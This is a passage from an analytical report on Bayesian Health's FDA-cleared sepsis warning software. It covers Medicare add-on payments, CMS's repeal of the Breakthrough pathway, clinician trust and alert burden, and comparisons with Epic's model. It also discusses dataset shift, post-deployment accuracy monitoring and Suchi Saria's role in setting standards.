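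Most of the false alarms occur because sepsis is rare. Neri Cohen, a physician who heads the company's clinical work, puts its prevalence at 2 to 4 percent in acute care and 20 to 40 percent among patients whom doctors already suspect of having it. Suppose the software monitored 1,000 such patients, 300 of them with sepsis, and had the same sensitivity and specificity as in the FDA study. It would flag 238 patients with sepsis and 73 without, so more than three in four flagged patients would have it, compared with about one in five in the study. The actual improvement would probably be smaller, because patients whom doctors wrongly suspect of sepsis tend to look like patients who have it.

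The 11.7 percent is much lower than the 38 percent of evaluated alerts that clinicians confirmed in the earlier Johns Hopkins study, but the two studies calculated their figures differently. The 38 percent reflects clinicians' opinions at the time. The FDA study counted every flag, including repeats, and checked it against a later review of the record and a 24-hour window.

The 19 percent of flagged encounters that had sepsis is more comparable to the roughly 25 percent derived from the Johns Hopkins counts, since both figures rely on a later check of the records. The cleared version flagged about 12.5 percent of encounters, while TREWS alerted on at most 7 percent (both derived), and sensitivity was similar. The hospitals and the criteria for sepsis differed, so this does not prove that the software became less selective. But for a hospital estimating how much staff time the flags will take,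 the FDA study is a better starting point than the 2022 results that the company highlighted when it announced the clearance.

### Medicare's extra payment

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, generally pays a hospital a fixed amount for an inpatient stay, based on the patient's diagnosis and its severity. A hospital that buys new technology therefore bears the cost until CMS has enough billing data to update its rates. The New Technology Add-on Payment (NTAP) covers part of that cost in the meantime. CMS released its rule for fiscal year 2027 on July 31, 2026 (CMS, *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page*, 2026), and the payments began on October 1.

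A summary of the rule by the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA) confirms the maximum of $61.84 per case for Bayesian Health's device. The payment is

add-on = the smaller of 0.65 × *C* and 0.65 × (*S* − *P*)

where *C* is the cost of the technology, *S* is the hospital's cost for the whole stay and *P* is the standard Medicare payment. If the stay costs less than the standard payment, there is no add-on. Dividing $61.84 by 0.65 gives a technology cost of about $95 per case, so the hospital bears at least $33 of it. If a stay costs $50 more than the standard payment, for example, Medicare adds $32.50.

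The $95 is an average cost per patient, because hospitals subscribe to the software rather than buying it for each patient. The average depends heavily on which patients are counted. For example, a hypothetical subscription of $1 million a year averages $100 per patient if 10,000 monitored patients are counted, but $1,000 if only 1,000 flagged patients are. CMS reviewed the estimated average cost and the assumptions about use. It also asked for advice on pricing subscription software in general, and the American College of Radiology's *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary* reports that CMS was still considering the question.

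The add-on payment for Bayesian Health's device is the smallest of the 16 that CMS approved through the same pathway that year. It applies only to inpatient stays under traditional Medicare, although the software monitors every eligible adult. A hospital receives no add-on for a patient who goes home from the emergency department, so the payment offsets only part of the subscription.

Bayesian Health argues for wider use of its software because sepsis is deadly and expensive, citing more than $50 billion a year in hospital costs. Saria said in May that continuous monitoring "should be the standard in every hospital". An add-on payment would make the software cheaper for hospitals to adopt. Most commenters supported CMS's proposal for the payment. Others raised concerns about the device's performance, or argued that hospitals should treat such software as an ordinary operating cost. CMS approved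 the payment without changes and replied that the company did not have to prove a substantial clinical improvement.

### The pathway that CMS is closing

Applicants for an NTAP normally have to show that their technology is new, that its cost makes the standard payment inadequate, and that it substantially improves diagnosis or treatment. An alternative pathway exempted Breakthrough Devices from showing substantial improvement and from the usual test of whether a product is too similar to an older one. Bayesian Health applied through this pathway, according to CMS's *Tracking Form for Applicants for New Technology Add-on Payments*. It still needed FDA authorization by May 1, 2026, and received it one day before the deadline. CMS rejected another applicant, the heart-imaging software CARA System, because it had not received authorization in time.

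An applicant can meet the normal test by showing that its product leads to earlier diagnosis and that this changes treatment, or by showing that it reduces deaths. Bayesian Health could have submitted the 2022 studies, but CMS did not have to decide whether they were good enough. The similarity test might also have been an obstacle. Glytec, which sells insulin-dosing software that also runs inside the EHR, applied through the normal pathway. CMS rejected the application because the software was substantially similar to its predicate and so dated from 2017. Bayesian Health could have argued that its product serves a different group of patients from ImmunoScore, but it would also have been relying on equivalence to ImmunoScore for FDA clearance.

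In its Medicare application, the company told CMS that the device helps to detect or predict sepsis "within the next 4 days". The FDA cleared it for sepsis developing within 24 hours, the window used in the validation study, so the clearance does not support the much stronger claim of four days' warning. HFMA's summary of the final rule still describes four days and does not explain the discrepancy.

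CMS is now repealing the alternative pathway, starting with applications for fiscal year 2028. It concluded that the pathway involved too little evaluation, and that Medicare patients and taxpayers would be better served if it paid extra only for technologies that had shown a substantial improvement. CMS also suspected that exempting manufacturers from this requirement had weakened their incentive to collect data on patient outcomes. That concern applies to sepsis software, for which there is little controlled evidence on deaths.

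MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, supported the repeal. The American College of Cardiology objected, as it noted in *CMS Releases 2027 IPPS Final Rule* (2026). Other opponents argued that the pathway gets important devices to patients sooner and that CMS had produced no data showing the pathway had led to poor approvals or wasted money.

Bayesian Health keeps its payment, which could continue until September 2029 under CMS's timing rules, though CMS sets the amount each year. Devices that had a Breakthrough designation by September 30, 2026 can still use the old pathway through fiscal year 2029 if the FDA authorizes them by May 1, 2028. If the company seeks an NTAP for another module that didn't have the designation by the September 2026 cutoff, it will have to show that the module substantially improves care.

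## Why does Saria say clinical AI must fit the workflow and be monitored?

Saria argues that a warning helps a patient only if a clinician sees it in time, believes it and acts on it. She also says hospitals must keep measuring accuracy, because patients and medical practice change after a model is deployed. FDA clearance does not guarantee that clinicians will act on warnings or that hospitals will keep measuring accuracy. In MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health’s Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026), Saria called clearance "only the floor" and said any AI tool that affects patient care should face similar scrutiny, even if no regulator reviews it.

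### From a prediction to an action

Saria came to this view after building accurate models that hardly anyone used. As a graduate student at Stanford, she helped develop a score for premature babies that predicted complications better than the Apgar score, the standard check at birth. In What's Your Problem's *Using AI to Help Doctors Save Lives* (2024), she recalled that the hospital had no way to put the new score into practice.

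Initially, only two or three clinicians used the first sepsis system at Johns Hopkins, and all of them had worked on the project. When Saria told one clinician to check a flagged patient for sepsis, the clinician replied that following up on every alerting system would leave no time for the day's work. Responding to an alert also took about a minute and a half, until her team cut it to around three seconds. Saria concluded that the problem was trust, "not math and data."

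Simple arithmetic with invented numbers supports part of this. Suppose the software detects 80 of every 100 sepsis cases in time, clinicians respond promptly to three quarters of those alerts, and a third of the responses change the treatment. Then 20 patients get different care. Raising sensitivity to 90 percent would increase that to about 23, while raising the prompt response rate to 95 percent would increase it to about 25. In practice the steps affect each other, because clinicians learn to ignore a model that gives many false alarms.

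Alert burden is therefore a serious objection to any new warning system, including this one. At the FDA study's rate of about 25 flags per 100 encounters, cutting the response to each flag from 90 seconds to three would save a hospital with 100 encounters a day about 36 minutes of clicking a day. But the software would also flag about ten patients a day who do not have sepsis. Examining each for ten minutes would take more than an hour and a half, and a better interface would not remove that work.

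James Leo of MemorialCare told MedCity News that clinicians there now get significantly fewer alerts than they did with previous tools, which he thinks is restoring their trust. A hospital that started with few alerts might see an increase instead.

Saria's technical answer is to have the software delay an alert when its prediction is uncertain. In a November 2024 lecture for the US National Science Foundation, she described a model that estimates its own uncertainty, including the uncertainty from missing test results. At each update, it weighs the downside of alerting now against the value of more data. Saria said this approach caught three to four times as many cases as standard methods at the same positive predictive value. The result comes from her own lab. Waiting also uses up some of the time that early detection is supposed to gain.

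### What clinicians said about TREWS

The best evidence on trust is the interview study by Henry and colleagues. Between October 2018 and April 2019, two graduate research assistants interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses from the emergency department, intensive care and the general wards. All 20 had used TREWS for at least six months. Three researchers coded the transcripts and identified common themes.

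The clinicians saw the system as a "second pair of eyes". It drew their attention to patients whose condition had changed, helped emergency staff decide whom to see next, and helped doctors and nurses coordinate treatment. They did not feel that it took over their judgment, and when they disagreed with an alert they went with their own view. Several pointed out that a doctor at the bedside sees things that are never recorded.

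They trusted TREWS because they had watched it work on their own patients, because a colleague or department head had recommended it, or because they had read about its validation. They also valued being able to question the developers and adjust the alerts' sensitivity to suit their patients. They did not need to understand the model to trust it, and some wrongly assumed that it checked measurements against fixed limits, as the old alert did.

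Several clinicians feared that if the system worked too well, colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves and lose skill. Others worried that regulators would use such systems to standardize care, and that patients would get unnecessary treatment when a doctor disagreed with an alert. When asked what would persuade them to act before they could see symptoms, they mentioned clinical trials, or the experience of dismissing an alert and later finding that the patient did have sepsis.

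The study helps explain why people use such a system, but it can't show how common these views are. The researchers interviewed established users at one hospital who had answered their request, so a nurse who gave up on TREWS after a month would not have qualified. The developers were also part of the research team. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that the hospital may have been unusually receptive and present their conclusions as ideas for others to test.

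The clinicians want trial evidence, but in the NSF lecture Saria described large randomized trials as "ridiculously expensive" and a bottleneck for new ideas. She prefers to evaluate software more cheaply, using the natural variation in how clinicians practice. But that variation partly reflects which patients are sicker or harder to diagnose, and this is the main weakness of the TREWS mortality study.

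### Too much trust

Saria shares the worry about overreliance. In the NSF lecture, she said the main danger of AI to patients is that clinicians will rely on it when it is wrong. She described a randomized study in which physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice that was sometimes incorrect. When the advice was correct, explanations that marked the relevant part of the image improved diagnosis more than those that showed similar images from other patients. Physicians who got the marked images also agreed with the AI faster.

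Her team measures "simple trust" as the share of findings on which the physician and the AI agree, divided by the time the physician takes. Maximizing this score is risky because quick agreement with a wrong answer also raises it. Saria suggested showing the AI's confidence as a possible remedy and a next step for research.

A sepsis flag that comes with a list of contributing factors could cause the same problem. A convincing list might help a doctor recognize a real case, but it might also lead the doctor to give antibiotics to a patient who doesn't need them. The FDA summary reports that the company tested whether users could understand and operate the device, but describes no test of how they respond to incorrect flags.

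### The comparison with Epic

People who argue for workflow design often contrast TREWS with the Epic Sepsis Model. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test of Epic's model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. It covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. At the alert threshold tested, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of those with sepsis, for a sensitivity of 33 percent and a positive predictive value of about 12 percent. The area under the curve was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

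TREWS did much better on both sensitivity and adoption, but this does not show that workflow was the reason. Wong and colleagues measured how well Epic's scores identified sepsis, not whether clinicians found the alerts easy to use. Clinicians would be unlikely to trust a tool that misses two thirds of cases, however well it fitted into their working day. The two systems also used different models, and researchers studied them in different hospitals with different criteria for sepsis.

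Even within Johns Hopkins, the effect of workflow is hard to separate from other changes. When the community hospital replaced its old rule with TREWS, it got a more accurate model, a new interface and a team of developers who attended staff meetings, all at about the same time. To isolate the effect of workflow, researchers would have to give similar wards the same model but vary the interface or the way they train staff.

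STAT, a health news site, reported in October 2022 that Epic had changed its model to use a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and to rely less on doctors' antibiotic orders. Epic also began advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The Michigan results are therefore a poor guide to how the current version compares with Bayesian Health's software.

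### Why accuracy decays

A model learns how the data in past records relate to sepsis. If that relationship or the mix of patients changes, the model may become less accurate even though its code stays the same, a problem called dataset shift. In April 2020, Michigan's hospital switched off the Epic model because changes in its patients during the COVID-19 pandemic were causing spurious alerts. COVID produced many of the same signs as sepsis, and the model had learned from patients who did not have COVID. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, which Saria and her co-authors published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021, uses this case as an example.

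Changes in what doctors do can have the same effect. In the NSF lecture, Saria said that around 2016 and 2017 Medicare's sepsis requirements led hospitals to order certain tests more often. Suppose doctors used to order a lactate test for 20 of 30 patients with sepsis and 50 of 970 without it. A patient for whom the test was ordered would have a 29 percent chance of having sepsis. If a new policy leads doctors to test 28 of the patients with sepsis and 250 of those without, that chance falls to 10 percent. A model that had learned to treat the order as a warning sign would then raise too many alerts.

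Saria's lab tries to prevent some of this before deployment. Researchers draw a diagram of what causes what and mark the relationships that are likely to change, such as the link between a doctor's ordering habits and sepsis. They then train a model that still uses the rest of the data but is mathematically guaranteed not to rely on the marked relationships. However, researchers can only mark changes they anticipate, and hardly anyone building a sepsis model in 2018 anticipated a new coronavirus.

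For monitoring after deployment, Saria described a method that detects new kinds of patient while allowing for ordinary changes, such as the difference between winter and summer admissions. It assumes that the new kind was rare in the earlier data, so a sudden increase stands out. An alarm could prompt a hospital to investigate before enough patients had been harmed for the problem to show up in the statistics.

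### The monitoring plan and "frozen" models

Bayesian Health's plan for the cleared product covers data collection, methods of analysis, and accuracy by encounter and by flag. If performance falls, the company is to investigate the cause, assess the effect on safety, take corrective action if necessary and inform users. This matches Saria's recommendations. But the FDA summary gives no schedule, no level of decline that would trigger action and no commitment to publish results.

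The file contains no monitoring results either, which is unsurprising because the company prepared the summary before the device was cleared. Diagnostics World reported in 2025 that Saria said results at later sites were "similar or better" than at Johns Hopkins, and that physician adoption had stayed above 90 percent for more than two years. Neither claim can replace monitoring data. Adoption can stay high while accuracy falls, especially if clinicians have come to trust the system.

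In the NSF lecture, Saria criticized existing models as "frozen" because they don't adapt to the real world. Henry and colleagues described TREWS as learning from clinicians' behavior over time. But the FDA's clearance contains no evidence that the product on sale keeps retraining itself. In the FDA documents, "continuous" refers to the predictions, which the software updates as new data arrive.

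The FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make specified changes to a model without a new application each time. Neither the clearance letter nor the summary mentions one for this device. Bayesian Health can improve its model without such a plan, but it must assess each change and submit a new application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It can make smaller changes under its own quality system if it reviews and documents them.

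This slows the company's response to dataset shift but protects patients from an update that makes the model worse. It may also limit how much each hospital can adjust the alerts. The clinicians in the interview study liked being able to tune them, but the FDA assessed the cleared device at a particular level of performance. A hospital that lowered the threshold to catch more cases would get more false alarms than the study found.

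### Measuring a system that changes its own results

Monitoring a sepsis warning system is hard because a correct warning can lead to treatment that prevents the sepsis it predicted. If 40 of 100 flagged patients would develop sepsis without early treatment, and prompt antibiotics prevent it in ten of them, the records will include only 30 cases. The PPV appears to have fallen from 40 to 30 percent, though the predictions are as good as before and the patients are better off. The PPV can also look too high if a doctor records a doubtful case as sepsis partly because the software suggested it.

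Retraining on such records could make matters worse. The model might learn that patients with certain warning signs usually recover, without learning that they recovered because someone treated them. Saria's proposed solution is to change what the model estimates. An ordinary model estimates

P(*Y* | *X* = *x*)

the probability of an outcome *Y*, such as sepsis or death, for patients with record *x*. Her lab instead trains models to estimate

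P(*Y* | *X* = *x*, do(*A* = *a*))

the probability of that outcome if clinicians took a particular action *a*, such as giving antibiotics now or waiting. This is the right question to ask, but answering it from hospital records requires knowing why doctors treated some patients and not others. If the reasons aren't in the record, the estimate can be wrong. The FDA summary does not explain how Bayesian Health's monitoring will separate a decline in accuracy from the effects of treatment.

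Monitoring also takes a lot of work. Estimating a sensitivity of about 80 percent to within five percentage points takes roughly 246 septic encounters (a derived figure). With sepsis in 3 percent of encounters, a hospital with 10,000 encounters a year would need about ten months to collect them. Saria said that reviewing one chart can easily take 30 minutes, so reading all 8,200 charts from that period would take about 4,100 hours. Computer screening like that used in the FDA study would greatly reduce this time. Bayesian Health could also pool data from its customers, but an average across many hospitals might hide a problem at one of them.

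### Who pays, and who sets the standard

Small hospitals will find this hardest because they have fewer cases to learn from and fewer staff. Saria accepts that good results alone will not persuade hospitals to buy a tool. TEDMED's *Bringing AI to the bedside* summarizes her 2020 argument that tools must also fit hospitals' financial incentives and that record systems must be open to outside software. In the 2024 interview with What's Your Problem, Saria said hospitals work on margins of 1 or 2 percent. She added that, by the company's own financial models, a system of four or five hospitals could gain at least $50 million from its products. She gave no breakdown, and a small rural hospital could not assume a proportionate gain.

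Financial incentives may also explain her complaint about where health AI is going. According to the show notes for her August 2026 interview with NEJM AI, she argues that tools increasingly prepare for visits, transcribe conversations and support billing, while comparatively few help clinicians care for patients. Hospitals can see within weeks that transcription saves time, and a mistake in a draft note is usually easier to correct than a missed case of sepsis. Saria wants software to become a third kind of medical treatment, alongside drugs and devices, with rigorous evidence behind it. That ambition is reasonable, though her company sells the kind of tool she says the industry neglects.

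The same is true of her case for regulation. In an interview with Vijay Pande, summarized by Andreessen Horowitz, Saria suggested that good regulation can speed up adoption by giving people confidence. This is her main answer to the worry that high standards hold back useful tools. But she also agreed when the host of What's Your Problem said that FDA approval would add to Bayesian Health's "moat", its protection from competitors. The company has already spent years on studies and clearance, so strict standards would be easier for it to meet than for a newcomer.

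People with a stake in Bayesian Health have given Saria some of the most sympathetic platforms for these views. Pande's firm is an investor, and Julie Yoo, whom it chose for the company's board, interviewed Saria for *Clinical AI Comes of Age* in July 2026. They discussed FDA approval, payment and why health care needs a higher standard of evidence than most software.

Saria also has a role in writing the standards. NSF (2024) lists her as a board member of the Coalition for Health AI, and Ayesha Khanna's *Dr. Suchi Saria* describes her as a co-founder. The coalition brings together hospitals, researchers and technology companies to agree on how to evaluate AI in health care. Its founding partners include Google, Microsoft and Mayo Clinic, which has developed a product with Bayesian Health. It makes sense to involve people who have deployed these systems, because they know where the systems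 fail. But some standards would favor established companies, for example by requiring costly studies before sale. A requirement to publish accuracy at every hospital after sale would test Bayesian Health as much as its rivals.
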